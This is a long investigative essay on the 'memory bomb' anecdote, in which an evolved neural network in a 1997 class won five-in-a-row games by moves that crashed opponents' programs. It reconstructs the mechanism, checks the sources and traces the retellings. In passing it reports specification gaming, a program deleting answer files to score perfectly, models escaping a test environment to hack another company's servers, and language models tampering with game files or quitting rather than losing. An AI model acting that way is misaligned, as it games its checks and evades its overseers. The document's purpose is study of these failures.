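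Call the total inputs to the two coordinate units z₁ and z₂. If the board already has a mark at (0, 0), an opponent with a rectangular dense board needs roughly

cells = e^(z₁) × e^(z₂) = e^(z₁ + z₂)

Suppose it crashes at 100 million cells. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so a network causes a crash if z₁ + z₂ is at least 18.4.

Suppose also that z₁ and z₂ vary independently across random networks, each normally distributed around 0. If each has a standard deviation of 3, their sum has a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.24. The threshold is then 4.34 standard deviations above the average, and about 7 networks in a million reach it. If each has a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and about 5 networks in a thousand reach it.

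With 200 networks, the first case would produce a crash in about one starting population in 700. In the second case, the chance that at least one network can crash the opponent before any evolution is about 60%.

The exponential units make this possible. With linear units and the same inputs, both coordinates would have to be around 10,000, thousands of standard deviations from the average. But exponential units are not enough by themselves, because the result depends heavily on the spread of z.

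That spread depends on the weights. In the group's Go design, every hidden neuron has an activation of 0.5 on an empty board. If n neurons connect to a coordinate unit through random weights with a standard deviation of 1, z has a standard deviation of √n/2. So 36 connections give the lower figure of 3, and 100 give 5.

Smaller starting weights would make the trick almost impossible to find by chance. *Reimplementing Fogel’s Tic-Tac-Toe Paper*, a guide to rebuilding a different evolved player for the three-by-three board, starts with weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A hundred connections with weights spread evenly over that range would give z a standard deviation of only 1.4. The crash threshold would be nine standard deviations away, so evolution would have to increase the weights first.

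### Why selection has little to climb

Evolution works best when a small improvement raises the score slightly, but a move either crashes the opponent or doesn't, so a network gets no credit for coming close. A network that opens 5,000 cells away is much closer to causing a crash than one that opens 50 cells away. If the opponent has enough memory for both moves, though, both networks have wasted a turn and will probably lose.

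Lubberts and Miikkulainen point out that, in general, selection has no basis for choosing between candidates if they all win or all lose. Richards and colleagues wanted a fine-grained fitness value in Go and could use the margin in points. Five-in-a-row has no natural margin, so the student may have counted only wins.

Time-outs would make the trick easier to find. If the opponent considers every cell of its board as a possible move and times out once there are a million of them, a network needs a z₁ + z₂ of only 13.8 to win. A square board is also easier to exploit, because one large coordinate is enough. The table shows roughly how many of a million random networks would beat each kind of opponent this way.

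| How the opponent fails | Standard deviation of 3 | Standard deviation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at 100 million cells, rectangular board | 7 | 4,600 |
| Times out at 1 million cells, rectangular board | 560 | 25,000 |
| Crashes at 100 million cells, square board | 2,100 | 64,000 |

With the lower spread, time-outs make a winning network about 80 times as common. If the networks played several opponents, time-outs could also help selection increase the distance of moves gradually, because each increase would earn more wins. A moderately distant move might time out the slowest opponent, a more distant one might crash a program that keeps many copies of its board, and a still more distant one might crash the rest.

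If the spread was large, the trick might have needed almost no evolution, and a student who entered a barely trained network could have won games this way by luck. But Lehman and colleagues attribute the discovery to evolution, which suggests that far-off moves became more common during training.

### From one network to the population

If all the other networks lose to the search program, the first network to crash it ranks first. But its offspring may not inherit the trick, because in SANE a new network takes part of its list of neurons from each parent. If half the neurons come from the winner and the other half add nothing on balance, a z of 9.2 falls to 4.6, and the coordinate falls from 10,000 to 100.

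Two features of the method would help the trick survive. The winning blueprint stays in the population unless an offspring replaces it, although mutation can change it. Selection also acts on the neurons. In the nine-by-nine Go experiments, each network used 500 of the 4,000 neurons. If only one network won any games, its neurons would be the only ones credited with wins, and all would fall within the top quarter that breeds. More networks would soon contain those neurons, which would tend to have weights that push the coordinates up.

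The training software also had to survive the opponent's crash, which probably meant running the two players separately. It had to restart the opponent too, at least after each crash. Otherwise every later network would have won by forfeit, whatever it played, and selection could not have favored far-off moves. Something similar happened in another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, about a system that evolves repairs to faulty programs. One candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and its peers.

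### How a crash becomes a win

A referee program can award a forfeit without detecting that a player has crashed. In 1997, Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts held a five-in-a-row tournament for its AI class. Three students wrote a referee program that gave the players their turns, checked for faulty moves and enforced time limits. The players wrote their moves to files.

Ruiz and colleagues report that in the 2017 version of the project, a program lost if it made an invalid move or took longer than ten seconds. The referee checked every 50 milliseconds whether the file of moves had changed. If a program had crashed, the file stayed the same until time ran out, and the referee declared the other player the winner.

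Counting a crash as a loss is a reasonable rule for a tournament, since a program that cannot answer has not finished the game. In training, the same rule raises a program's fitness when its opponent crashes.

Organisers have scored such games differently. computer-go.info's *1985 Usenix Computer Go Tournament* describes a contest in which weak play repeatedly crashed the strongest program, Nemesis. Two of its opponents habitually filled in their own safe spaces, and a third kept playing when it should have passed. Nemesis hit an internal error after about 300 moves, apparently because it had run out of buffers, the memory it sets aside for temporary data. It crashed in six of its eight games.

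The judges decided to give most weight to skill at Go. They recorded the six games as "other", neither won nor lost, and placed Nemesis second with two wins. Under a strict forfeit rule, each of the three weaker programs would have had two wins over Nemesis. These games are good evidence that bad moves can crash a stronger program in a real tournament, although nobody had evolved the weaker programs to do it.

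Scoring a crash as a tie would weaken the incentive to cause one, but not remove it. MacTech reports on a 1997 programming contest whose organiser stopped games and declared them ties when a player took longer than 20 seconds. Several entries used delaying tactics to take advantage of this scoring. A tie is better than a loss for a network that would otherwise lose every game, so selection could still favour far-off moves.

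In a gomoku assignment at Columbia University, a program that runs out of time loses its move rather than the game. Under that rule, a network that crashed its opponent would still need to line up five marks. A sensible player could do this easily with no one blocking it, but a network that kept choosing scattered cells might never manage it. Selection would then favour networks that could both crash the opponent and build a line.

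Richards and colleagues counted very long games as losses for the network in their Go experiments, because unskilled players could prolong a game almost indefinitely by filling in their own territory. Networks that played this way became less common. The researchers had anticipated the problem, but a student would have had to think about the opponent's memory to write a similar rule against far-off moves.

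### Whether the move was legal

The far-off move was almost certainly legal. Ruiz and colleagues require a program to play its own colour, in turn, on an empty cell, with one exception for the second player's first move. Their board has edges, but on an infinite board a distant empty cell meets the same conditions as a nearby one. The four-in-a-row puzzle in Communications of the ACM relies on this, since its solution has to work wherever the second player replies.

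The forfeits also suggest that "non-existent" means outside the opponents' arrays rather than against the rules, since a referee who considered the move invalid would normally have given the loss to the network. The competition may have had an unrecorded limit on coordinates, but then it would have had to let the network break that limit repeatedly.

Whether the tactic was fair is a separate question. Montana State University's *Program 4*, a gomoku assignment from 2007, barred students from exploiting flaws in the program that ran the games. Even this rule would not clearly forbid the memory bomb, because the flaw it exploited was in the opposing programs.

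### Ways to prevent it

The simplest fix would be to limit the coordinates. If no mark could be more than 1,000 cells from the starting point in either direction, a dense board would need at most about four million cells, or 4 MB at one byte per cell. But a program that kept 200 copies would still need 800 MB, and one that considered every cell might time out. A better rule would require each mark to be within ten cells of an earlier one. This would exclude hardly any useful moves, and no mark in a 50-mark game could be more than 490 cells from the first.

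Gomocup, a current tournament, avoids the problem by using boards of 15 by 15 or 20 by 20, according to its *Detail Information*. It also disqualifies programs that fail in more than 10% of their games through time-outs, crashes or illegal moves, including moves outside the board. Under that rule, a network that kept naming distant cells would be disqualified instead of its opponents.

Testing the entries beforehand is less reliable. Portland State University's *Fall 2000 CS 441/541 Lines Of Action Tournament* (2000) reports that only 6 of 13 entries qualified by completing games against a test program without crashing or breaking the rules. Such a test would catch a five-in-a-row program that uses a dense board only if the test program itself made far-off moves.

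A memory-safe referee would store the marks sparsely and run each player separately with its own memory limit. This would protect the match and the other player, but a program with a dense board would still crash. A replay would not help much either, because a network with no randomness would make the same opening move and the opponent would crash again. In training, the student could have removed the incentive by recording a crash as no result and giving the network no credit for it.

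### A small reconstruction

No one seems to have published a reconstruction of the memory bomb. One would be fairly easy to build, since UT Austin's *Software/Data* still lists SANE-C, the group's 1997 C version of the method, and a Java version from 1998.

The networks could have 100 hidden neurons, a 19-by-19 input window, and two exponential output units with separate outputs for the signs. Each of 200 networks would play ten games per generation, moving first in half of them, and its fitness would be the number of games it won. The experimenter should do 20 runs of 300 generations each, half with a standard deviation of 3 for z in the starting population and half with 5.

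The opponent would be a simple search program that looks one turn ahead and considers only cells near existing marks. Each copy would run separately with 64 MB of memory and restart before every game. The referee would use a sparse board and fixed coordinates, and would record whether each loss came from a line of five, a memory failure, a time-out or some other error. If the opponent took a millisecond per move and made 20 moves a game, its computing time would total a little over three hours per run.

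Four versions would separate the possible causes:

| Opponent's board | Network's output units | Score for a crash | Expected result if the story's explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Exponential | Win | Far-off moves take over |
| Sparse | Exponential | Win, but no memory crashes expected | Far-off moves stay uncommon |
| Dense | Linear | Win | Far-off moves almost never appear |
| Dense | Exponential | No result | Far-off moves stay uncommon |

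Results that matched the table would show that the encoding, the dense boards and the forfeit rule are together enough to produce the behaviour. The runs would also show how large the starting weights have to be. If far-off moves came to dominate against the sparse board too, something other than memory would be favouring them, such as the way the network's program handles occupied cells.

If they failed to take over against the dense board, we could use the records to help find out why. Perhaps no network reached the threshold, and the next step would be to try larger weights or a version with time-outs. Or some networks might crash the opponent but fail to pass the ability on, which would suggest that crossover was the problem. If they still failed under different weights, time limits and breeding rules, we would have good reason to doubt that evolution found the trick the way Lehman and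 colleagues describe.

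## What evidence survives of the class and the tournament

No one seems to have published the network's code, a record of its games or a paper about it. The surviving evidence is the paragraph by Lehman and colleagues, one sentence in a textbook that Miikkulainen co-wrote, and a set of documents from the AI class he taught in 2000. Only the class documents date from near the time of the tournament, but they concern a different year and game.

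### How the story got into print

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, who organised the 2018 collection, sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which draw on the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a selected submission became a co-author of the paper.

The organisers wanted a written record because researchers had mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth, in research groups, at conferences and as comic relief in talks. They warn that oral tradition is "prone to error and outright loss". The memory bomb was about 20 years old by then, and people who tell a story for that long tend to keep the surprising part and drop whatever weakens it, such as the games the network lost. The selection may have made this worse, because the organisers call the collection "greatest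 hits", and a story that has become more entertaining through retelling is more likely to be included.

The abstract of "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" describes the accounts as first-hand and the collection as fact-checked. The introduction explains how the editors gathered and chose the stories, but not how they checked them. They could have sent each edited text back to the person who submitted it, which would catch the editors' mistakes but not the submitter's.

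The memory bomb paragraph has only two citations, both for the neuroevolution method, and neither covers the competition. Some other stories in the collection are better documented. Robert Feldt's story about a simulated aircraft landing also dates from 1997, and the collection cites a work on the experiment itself. Marc Schoenauer's story about underground rock layers includes a published quotation from an expert who rejected the evolved solutions. William Punch's account of carbon atoms that evolution piled onto a single point has no citation at all.

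Whoever checked the memory bomb story also missed that one of the two papers it cites used a method other than SANE. The mistake is minor, but opening the paper would have revealed it, so the checking probably didn't cover every technical detail.

Lehman and colleagues warn of one problem with such testimony, that hindsight makes results look more predictable than they were. They argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. But being surprised by a result doesn't help anyone remember its details 20 years later. The experimenter here was also a student, and the paragraph names only the teacher.

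### What each witness could know

Miikkulainen is the most likely source of the story, though being a co-author doesn't prove it. He also worked on the video game NERO, and the collection includes a story about robots in that game that evolved a way to walk up walls, so he could have become a co-author through that submission alone. Still, he is very unlikely to have put his name on a paper with a story about his own class if nothing like it had happened.

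As the teacher, he could know first-hand that the competition took place, what the rules were and roughly how the entries did. He would also have been able to understand how the network worked, because his group had developed the method.

He probably knew about the training only second-hand. Students normally do their projects on their own, so he would have learned what happened from the student's report or from a conversation. The claim that evolution produced the far-off move therefore depends on what the student noticed and told him.

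He may not have seen the crashes himself either. The messages to the 2000 class (Miikkulainen and Mayberry, 2000) show that Miikkulainen set the assignments, while Mayberry, the teaching assistant, loaded the programs, ran the tournaments, posted the results and wrote to the students about their mistakes. If the 1997 class worked the same way, its teaching assistant was the person most likely to have watched the programs fail. Lehman and colleagues write that the reason for the wins "turned out to be" memory, but they don't say who worked this out.

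The students whose programs crashed would also be good witnesses, and there could be many of them. In 2000, 23 of the 27 students on the grade list received a mark for the first game-playing assignment, so in a class of that size the network would have had about 20 opponents.

David Moriarty, who developed SANE, is also a co-author of the 2018 paper, but that doesn't show that he saw the competition. He finished his dissertation in 1997 and may or may not have still been in Austin when it was held. He and Miikkulainen had also evolved a controller for a robot arm that found a way to work without the arm's main motor, and that example would have suited the collection just as well.

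Nothing connects Moriarty to the five-in-a-row program, and a student could have written it without his help. In 2000, Miikkulainen told his class where to find the group's neuroevolution software and suggested the Java version of SANE as probably the easiest to start with. A student in 1997 could have started with the C version.

Two other authors had links to the group. Kenneth Stanley was one of Miikkulainen's PhD students by about 1999 and could have heard the story there. Lehman published papers with Miikkulainen in 2013 and 2014, so he could easily have asked him follow-up questions, but he might also have trusted a colleague's account without checking it.

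The best witness is the student, who could explain the output units, the training opponents and when the far-off moves appeared. The student might be one of the paper's authors, but Lehman and colleagues don't indicate this.

### The AI class in 2000

The course documents easiest to find online come from fall 2000, when the course number was CS381K. *CS381K Artificial Intelligence* (Miikkulainen, 2000) lists homework as 40% of the grade, the midterm as 20%, the final exam as 35% and participation as 5%, which left nothing for a capstone project. Lehman and colleagues don't give a course number, so CS381K is only the most likely candidate for the class in the story.

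UT Austin's *CS381K Homework Assignments* (2000) describes the four homework assignments as small programming projects in Lisp. Two of them led to tournaments. The first was the connect-four assignment, for which Miikkulainen prescribed minimax search. It ran from 20 September to 4 October, according to UT Austin's course schedule. An assignment on machine learning followed from 1 to 22 November. Students apparently kept the same game and added some form of learning to their programs.

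| | Competition in the story, 1997 | October tournament, 2000 | November tournament, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Five-in-a-row | Connect-four | Apparently connect-four |
| Board | Infinite | Infinite grid with stacked pieces | Apparently the same |
| Place in the course | Capstone project | Homework 1 of 4 | Homework 3 of 4 |
| Method | Free choice, mostly search | Prescribed search | Free choice of learning method |
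| Neural networks | One SANE entry | Not part of the assignment | Allowed, with SANE among the suggested software |

The November tournament resembles the story much more closely. Miikkulainen encouraged students to try different methods and offered credit for unusual ones. When several asked about evolving neural networks to evaluate positions, he said it was fine. A student in this class could easily have entered an evolved network against search programs.

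He also said that, in his experience, evolved networks had often had trouble scoring positions accurately, and that ranking the alternatives usually worked better. For Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each move in each position, he suggested limiting the size of the board description and the choice of moves. A designer of the 1997 network would have had to ignore this advice, because a network that only ranked a limited set of nearby moves could never have made a far-off one.

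The assignment may have changed from a capstone project to homework between 1997 and 2000. The 1997 competition may also have been homework, and someone later remembered a tournament near the end of term as the capstone. The difference mainly affects how long the student had to train the network.

#### Training between the tournaments

On 27 October 2000, five days before the learning assignment began, Mayberry made the compiled programs from the connect-four tournament available on the department's machines, in case students wanted to play against each other's entries. A student who was evolving a network for the November tournament could therefore have trained it against classmates' search programs.

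There is no record that the 1997 class also had an earlier tournament. If it did, and the programs were shared, the student would have had a ready-made set of opponents. That would explain how the network could have met a vulnerable opponent while it was still evolving, which is one of the harder parts of the story to account for. Classmates who reused their old board code in the final competition would have kept the same weakness.

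Three weeks would have been just about enough time. At a little over an hour per generation, the earlier estimate for a fast opponent, a student could run about 450 generations without a break. The group's nine-by-nine Go networks needed an average of 260 to beat Wally. Miikkulainen seems to have considered the schedule tight, since he warned the 2000 class that neuroevolution might take weeks to show its full benefit.

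Mayberry required students to hand in their programs already trained, with training switched off. The far-off move would therefore have had to evolve before the competition, and a single fixed network would then have played all the games.

#### Why connect-four was harder to break

The grid in 2000 was infinite, but its shape made the memory bomb less effective. In connect-four, a piece drops to the bottom of a column or onto the pieces already there. A player can choose a distant column but can't place a piece at a great height. The memory for a dense board therefore grows only in proportion to the distance:

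cells = columns between the outermost pieces × height of the tallest stack

If the tallest stack has ten pieces, a move a million columns away requires about 10 million cells, or 10 MB at one byte per cell. To fill a machine with 64 MB, the move would have to be about 6.4 million columns away. A network with the reconstructed exponential output unit could reach that column, but the exponent z would have to rise from about 9 to 15.7. In five-in-a-row, a move about 8,000 cells away in both directions is enough to fill the same memory.

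Time-outs would have been a more serious risk, because every column between the outermost pieces is a possible move. Even so, the lack of memory crashes in 2000 wouldn't be good evidence against a crash in the 1997 game.

#### What the class messages add

Nobody mentions a crash or a memory problem in the messages, which run from 31 August to 18 December 2000. Mayberry does mention many other faults. After the October tournament, he complained about time limits written directly into the code, missing logs and programs that couldn't play against other programs. Before the November one, he found untrained entries and files that conflicted with other students' files. He would probably also have mentioned a network that crashed one program after another, so it is unlikely that the memory bomb happened in 2000 and was later misdated.

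In a message on 30 September, Mayberry asked everyone to check moves for validity because "a few programs from previous classes have made invalid moves and claims". The claims were presumably false claims of victory. Earlier classes had therefore written game-playing programs too, which makes a 1997 competition more plausible, but Mayberry doesn't say which years or which games.

Little connects the invalid moves with the "non-existent" moves in the story. Mayberry was asking students to make sure that their own programs didn't repeat the mistake, and he treated the check as an easy addition, since they only had to print an error message when they detected an invalid move. He never links the problem to memory.

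Miikkulainen doesn't mention the memory bomb either, even in his long reply about evolving networks for the game. The story was only three years old and would have been a good example of what neuroevolution can do. He may have already told it in a lecture on neuroevolution four days earlier, or he may not have wanted to give students the idea.

Time pressure helps explain how graduate students could have written fragile programs. They had two weeks for the connect-four program, and Mayberry thought that many, if not most, had left it until the last minute. He gave many of them a second chance to correct errors. Students in a hurry would probably choose the simplest board that worked in their own tests.

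The class's rules in 2000 make it harder to explain why so many programs would share a weakness. Students could discuss concepts and specific problems in their code, but they couldn't share code or design a program together. If the 1997 class had the same rules, any shared board code would have had to come from the course staff.

### Tellings before and after 2018

A version of the story from before 2018 would be valuable because it would be closer to the event and independent of the organisers' call. Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks*, a set of tutorial slides from about 2015, doesn't include the five-in-a-row network. Several of the slides cover Othello, where evolution found a strategy that was new to the researchers, and he also mentions the robot arm with the broken motor.

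This is weak evidence, because the slides don't record what he said aloud and his game examples come from published research rather than class projects. Recordings of his talks and lectures would be a better place to look, since Lehman and colleagues describe talks as one of the ways such stories spread.

The story appears in a textbook that Miikkulainen wrote with three others (Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroevolution*). His November 2025 mailing-list post announced the free online edition, with a print edition to follow in 2026, and advertised the book's demos and exercises (Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*).

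A draft of the chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior* covers the story in one sentence, which includes the far-off move and the memory crashes and calls the game gomoku. The draft leaves out the year, the class, SANE, the exponential output units and the fact that the far-off move came right away. It also doesn't describe the board as infinite, which makes the trick harder to follow.

The sentence adds only the name of the game and that the opponents were programs "submitted into a tournament". It gives no results. The surrounding passage presents the trick as one of several creative solutions, along with the robot arm and a simulated spacecraft that turned around to stop because it had no jets to brake with.

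The textbook is not an independent source. Its draft and the 2018 paper use the same words to say that the opponents "crashed because they ran out of memory". Either the textbook authors adapted the earlier text or the same person wrote both. The draft cites the 2020 journal version of the collection and three papers by Miikkulainen and his students for its whole group of examples. Judging by their titles, those three papers are about other subjects, including the robot arm and a satellite assistant.

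Miikkulainen repeated the central claim in the textbook several years later. He had time to correct it after the 2018 paper brought it to a wider audience, but he kept the same explanation.

### Records that could settle the matter

In 2000, each student had to submit log output and a report on how their program worked, its major problems and how it could play better. The course staff also posted the results of individual games. If the 1997 class kept similar records, documents that could confirm the story once existed. The most useful would be the student's report on the network. Old department backups might contain it, or the student might have kept a copy.

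Miikkulainen could also help by naming the teaching assistant and, with permission, the student. Their memories would be almost 30 years old, but they could answer questions that he may never have been able to answer.

| Claim | Best support | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI class in 1997 | Lehman and colleagues, and his AI course in 2000 | A 1997 course page or university timetable |
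| The class held a five-in-a-row competition on an infinite board | Lehman and colleagues, and similar tournaments in 2000 | The assignment sheet or tournament rules |
| One entry was a network evolved with SANE | Lehman and colleagues | The student's report or source code |
| The network had exponential output units | Lehman and colleagues | The source code |
| Far-off moves won many games | Lehman and colleagues; the textbook repeats that such a move could win | Results with a list of moves for each game |
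| The opponents ran out of memory | Lehman and colleagues, repeated in the textbook | Error messages, or an opponent's code and a replay of the game |
| Evolution found the trick | Lehman and colleagues, repeated in the textbook | Training logs, saved networks or the student's own account |

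## How the story was retold and what it was used to show

Lehman and colleagues posted their collection in March 2018, and a technology news site covered the memory bomb story that month. Writers have since told it as a joke about literal-minded computers and as a warning about more powerful ones.

### The retellings

Slashdot's *Hilarious (and Terrifying?) Ways Algorithms Have Outsmarted Their Creators* (2018) draws on a Popular Mechanics article and points readers to the paper. In this version, the program won by "requesting moves involving extremely long memory addresses", which crashed the opponent's computer. The post treats the anecdotes as funny, but adds that evolutionary algorithms and neural networks could accidentally produce dangerous solutions in the same way.

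In April 2018, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published a list of specification gaming examples that she had compiled from several earlier lists. It started with 30 examples, and readers could submit more through a form. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes the memory bomb in a single line, saying that an evolved player "makes invalid moves far away in the board" and its opponents run out of memory and crash. Krakovna found the list useful for arguing that safety problems need general solutions. People who hear one example tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole, but this reply is less convincing after 50 examples.

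Tom Simonite covered similar cases in WIRED that August. In a passage that The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted, a bot "deep in a game of tic-tac-toe" figures out that improbable moves make its opponent crash.

Janelle Shane, a scientist who writes about the odd things AI systems do, tells the story in her blog post *When algorithms surprise us* and in her 2019 book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. In *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, a Gizmodo interview about the book, she uses it to show that even simple programs can exploit flaws in their surroundings.

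*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions the story in one clause. It lists the tic-tac-toe bot alongside a boat in a racing game that kept circling a harbour for points instead of finishing the race, and simulated robots that "wiggled" up walls.

The 2025 neuroevolution textbook that Miikkulainen co-wrote also repeats the story. So does an online encyclopedia, in its article on reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. By 2026 the article also included a much more serious case from July of that year, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark test.

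### Where the citations lead

The citations form a small tree:

- Lehman and colleagues
  - Popular Mechanics
    - Slashdot, which also points to the paper
  - *Specification Gaming Examples*
  - Rudner and Toner, who cite the 2020 journal version
  - The 2025 textbook, which also cites the journal version
- No source given for the story, but probably the same paper
  - Simonite's passage on The Lowdown Blog
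  - Shane's *When algorithms surprise us*
  - Shane's interview with Gizmodo
    - The encyclopedia article

The citations in four of the eight retellings lead to the 2018 account. The encyclopedia article's citations lead to Shane's interview and no further. No citation leads to a different account of the event.

Shane's blog post almost certainly draws on the same paper. It gives the same year, 1997, and the story just before the tic-tac-toe one, about a program that deleted the stored answers to get a perfect score, is also in the paper. But Shane adds that the programs played each other remotely, which Lehman and colleagues don't mention.

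Shane could have heard the story somewhere else. She told Gizmodo that her interest in AI began with a talk on evolutionary algorithms just after high school, which she remembers mainly for stories of this kind. One was about an evolved lens system with a lens 50 feet thick. Lehman and colleagues tell a similar story with a lens over 20 metres (about 66 feet) thick, so some of these anecdotes circulated with different numbers. If Shane had also heard about the memory bomb at a talk, her version would be partly independent. She doesn't suggest that she did, and "remotely" may just be a guess at how such a competition would work.

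Krakovna's list has separate columns for the original source of each example and for whoever passed it on. In the copy, 14 entries trace back to the 2018 collection. Twelve also cite an earlier publication about the experiment. For the other two, the memory bomb and the carbon atoms that evolution piled onto a single point, the collection is the original source.

That difference is easy to miss in a long list. One reader praised the list for providing sourced examples they knew were real. Before it existed, they had to come up with examples in conversation and couldn't be sure they had really happened. Their confidence is reasonable for most of the entries, but following up the memory bomb leads to one paragraph, with no record of the competition to support it.

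Bayes' rule shows why the retellings don't make the event any more likely. Let T mean that it happened roughly as described, A that the 2018 account exists, and R that someone retold it:

odds of T given A and R = odds of T × P(A | T) / P(A | not T) × P(R | A, T) / P(R | A, not T)

A writer who knows the story only from the 2018 account would retell it in the same way whether or not it was true, so the retelling doesn't change the odds that it happened. Suppose we start with even odds, and that the 2018 account is ten times as likely to exist if the event happened as if it didn't. The account raises the odds to 10 to 1, and eight such retellings leave them there. If the student then came forward independently with the same story, and that was five times as likely if it was true, the odds would rise to 50 to 1.

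The textbook is a partial exception, because Miikkulainen could have dropped a story about his own class if he had come to doubt it. For him, the last fraction is probably a little above 1.

### What the retellings changed

The table shows which details of the original each version keeps.

| Version | The class | The date | The output encoding | The forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Graduate AI class at UT Austin | 1997 | Exponential units | Yes |
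| Slashdot | No, "an AI project" | No | No | Yes, as a win by default |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | No | No | No | No |
| The Lowdown Blog | No | No | No | No |
| *When algorithms surprise us* | No, "some programmers" | 1997 | No | Yes |
| Gizmodo | No, a programmer | The 1990s | No | Yes |
| Rudner and Toner | No | No | No | No, only that the crashes won games |
| Encyclopedia article | No | No | No | No, only that the crashes won games |

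All of the retellings leave out that the programs were written for a class. Without that detail, the opponents sound like the work of professional programmers rather than students with a deadline, which makes it more surprising that so many of them crashed.

The output encoding is the more important detail lost in the retelling. Readers who don't know about the exponential units will think the program devised the whole trick itself, when a person had built the part that let it make far-off moves.

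The shortest versions also leave readers to assume that a crash counted as a win.

Other changes affect what the program seems to have done. *Specification Gaming Examples* changed "non-existent" moves to "invalid" ones, which suggests that the program broke the rules without penalty, although the moves were almost certainly legal. Slashdot replaced distant cells with long memory addresses. This makes the trick sound more like a hacker's attack on the computer, but the network would have sent only coordinates.

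Lehman and colleagues write of "a lot of wins", but in both of Shane's versions the program wins all its games. That would mean every opponent had a vulnerable board, which is much harder to believe. A commenter on Slashdot put the coordinates in the billions, a figure that doesn't come from the paper.

The original network made its far-off move right away, but in Simonite's version the bot figures out the trick deep in a game. This makes the discovery the result of a single player thinking during a match instead of many generations of selection.

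### Creativity, specification gaming or a software fault

Lehman and colleagues present the story as an example of evolution's creativity, using a standard definition of creative as both original and effective. The far-off move was original in that nobody seems to have planned it. It was effective at winning, but not at playing five-in-a-row in any ordinary sense, so calling it creative means accepting the score as the measure of success. The student also deserves some credit for the encoding.

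Lehman and colleagues also argue that such exploits are useful because they reveal bugs that would otherwise stay hidden. In Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft landing, for example, the evolved controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. According to Lehman and colleagues, what Feldt learned led to early work on using evolution to test software. The memory bomb led to no comparable work. The bug was in the classmates' programs rather than the student's own experiment, and the account doesn't mention anyone fixing a board afterwards.

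Krakovna treats the case as specification gaming, as do Rudner and Toner. Rudner and Toner's brief distinguishes what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the objective the designer builds in (the design specification) and what the system ends up doing (the revealed specification). In the tic-tac-toe case, the design specification was presumably the number of wins, including forfeits, and the revealed specification was a far-off opening move.

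It is unclear from the account whether the student wanted a strong player or just wins, so the ideal specification is unknown. Rudner and Toner describe gaming as using techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted". That is too strong a description of crashing opponents with far-off moves, since a student who enters a competition presumably wants to win some games.

The event can also be seen as an ordinary software fault, with evolution as only an unusual source of bad input. Programs often fail on unexpected input, and testers feed them random or extreme values to find such faults. A person who mistyped a coordinate could have crashed a program that used a dense board just as easily as the network did.

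If the student had recorded crashes as no result, far-off moves would still have crashed the classmates' programs, but those moves would not have spread. The software fault therefore explains the crashes, and the scoring explains why far-off moves became common. Calling the result creative is a judgement that doesn't explain the crashes or the spread of the moves.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes another case of evolution producing crashes, from a 2008 paper by Salge and colleagues on AI players for a strategy game. Players that lost were more likely to be "killed", so crashing the game was an advantage, and several players developed ways to do it. Their crashes ended the game for everyone and saved a player from a likely loss, whereas in the memory bomb only the opponent crashed and the network received a win. Because the 2008 case comes from a separate experiment, it supports the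 general idea better than any number of retellings of the 1997 story.

#### Whether anyone would have caught it

Rudner and Toner write that the simplest failures of this kind, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, usually become obvious well before anyone uses the system in the real world. They see fixing them as a challenge for engineers and less of a concern for high-level decision-makers.

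They are more concerned about problems that don't show up in tests. One of their examples is an Amazon tool for rating job applicants, trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. After several months, the engineers discovered that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

A log that recorded only wins and losses would have shown a network that kept improving, so someone had to look at the games to find the fault. The memory bomb still seems to belong with the simple failures, because a program that stops in the middle of a game is hard to miss. It is unclear whether anyone found the fault before the competition. If not, it went unnoticed until the network was already in use for its only purpose, which makes the story a small exception to the rule in the brief.

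The brief is also from 2021, when Rudner and Toner could write that most machine learning systems performed narrow, well-defined tasks. Catching a problem before deployment is less reassuring when the test itself can do damage, as in the Hugging Face case, where the models broke into another company's servers while still in testing.

### Whether the network was trying to crash its opponents

In Simonite's version, the bot "figured out" the trick, which makes it sound as if the bot knew what it was doing. Selecting bots for wins can produce the trick without any such knowledge.

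In the reconstruction, the network has no input for the opponent's memory. When the opponent crashes, the game ends, so the network doesn't run again and receives no sign of the crash. The evolutionary algorithm receives the result as a win and uses it to decide which networks to copy. The winning network's weights stay the same throughout.

Suppose that the opponents never ran out of memory, but a faulty referee awarded the game to anyone who played more than 10,000 cells from the starting point. If the wins and losses were the same as before, and the algorithm used the same random numbers, it would keep the same networks, make the same changes to them, and end up with the same final network. So the network's weights can't contain anything specifically about crashing an opponent.

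An experimenter could also play the finished network against a program with a sparse board, which far-off moves would not crash. A player that was trying to cause a crash would have a reason to change its approach after such a move failed. The finished network would probably open with the same far-off move in the next game and lose again.

A Slashdot commenter similarly argued that a human player would ask what happens if the trick fails. Failure would leave them worse off than a reasonable move would, so they would try it only in a desperate position. The network had no way of weighing that risk and took it in game after game.

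Lehman and colleagues write that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Shane's use of the story fits this view. She told Gizmodo that even early, simple programs exploited flaws, and that great sophistication is not the reason programs do it.

Recent language models can interfere with an opponent much more directly. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), an experiment in which language models played tic-tac-toe, the models most often interfered by editing the file that stored the game. They set up a board one move from a win, removed the opponent's pieces or gave themselves an extra turn. Some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the module that chose the opponent's moves with a weaker algorithm. When told not to lose, models often left the game rather than risk a losing move.

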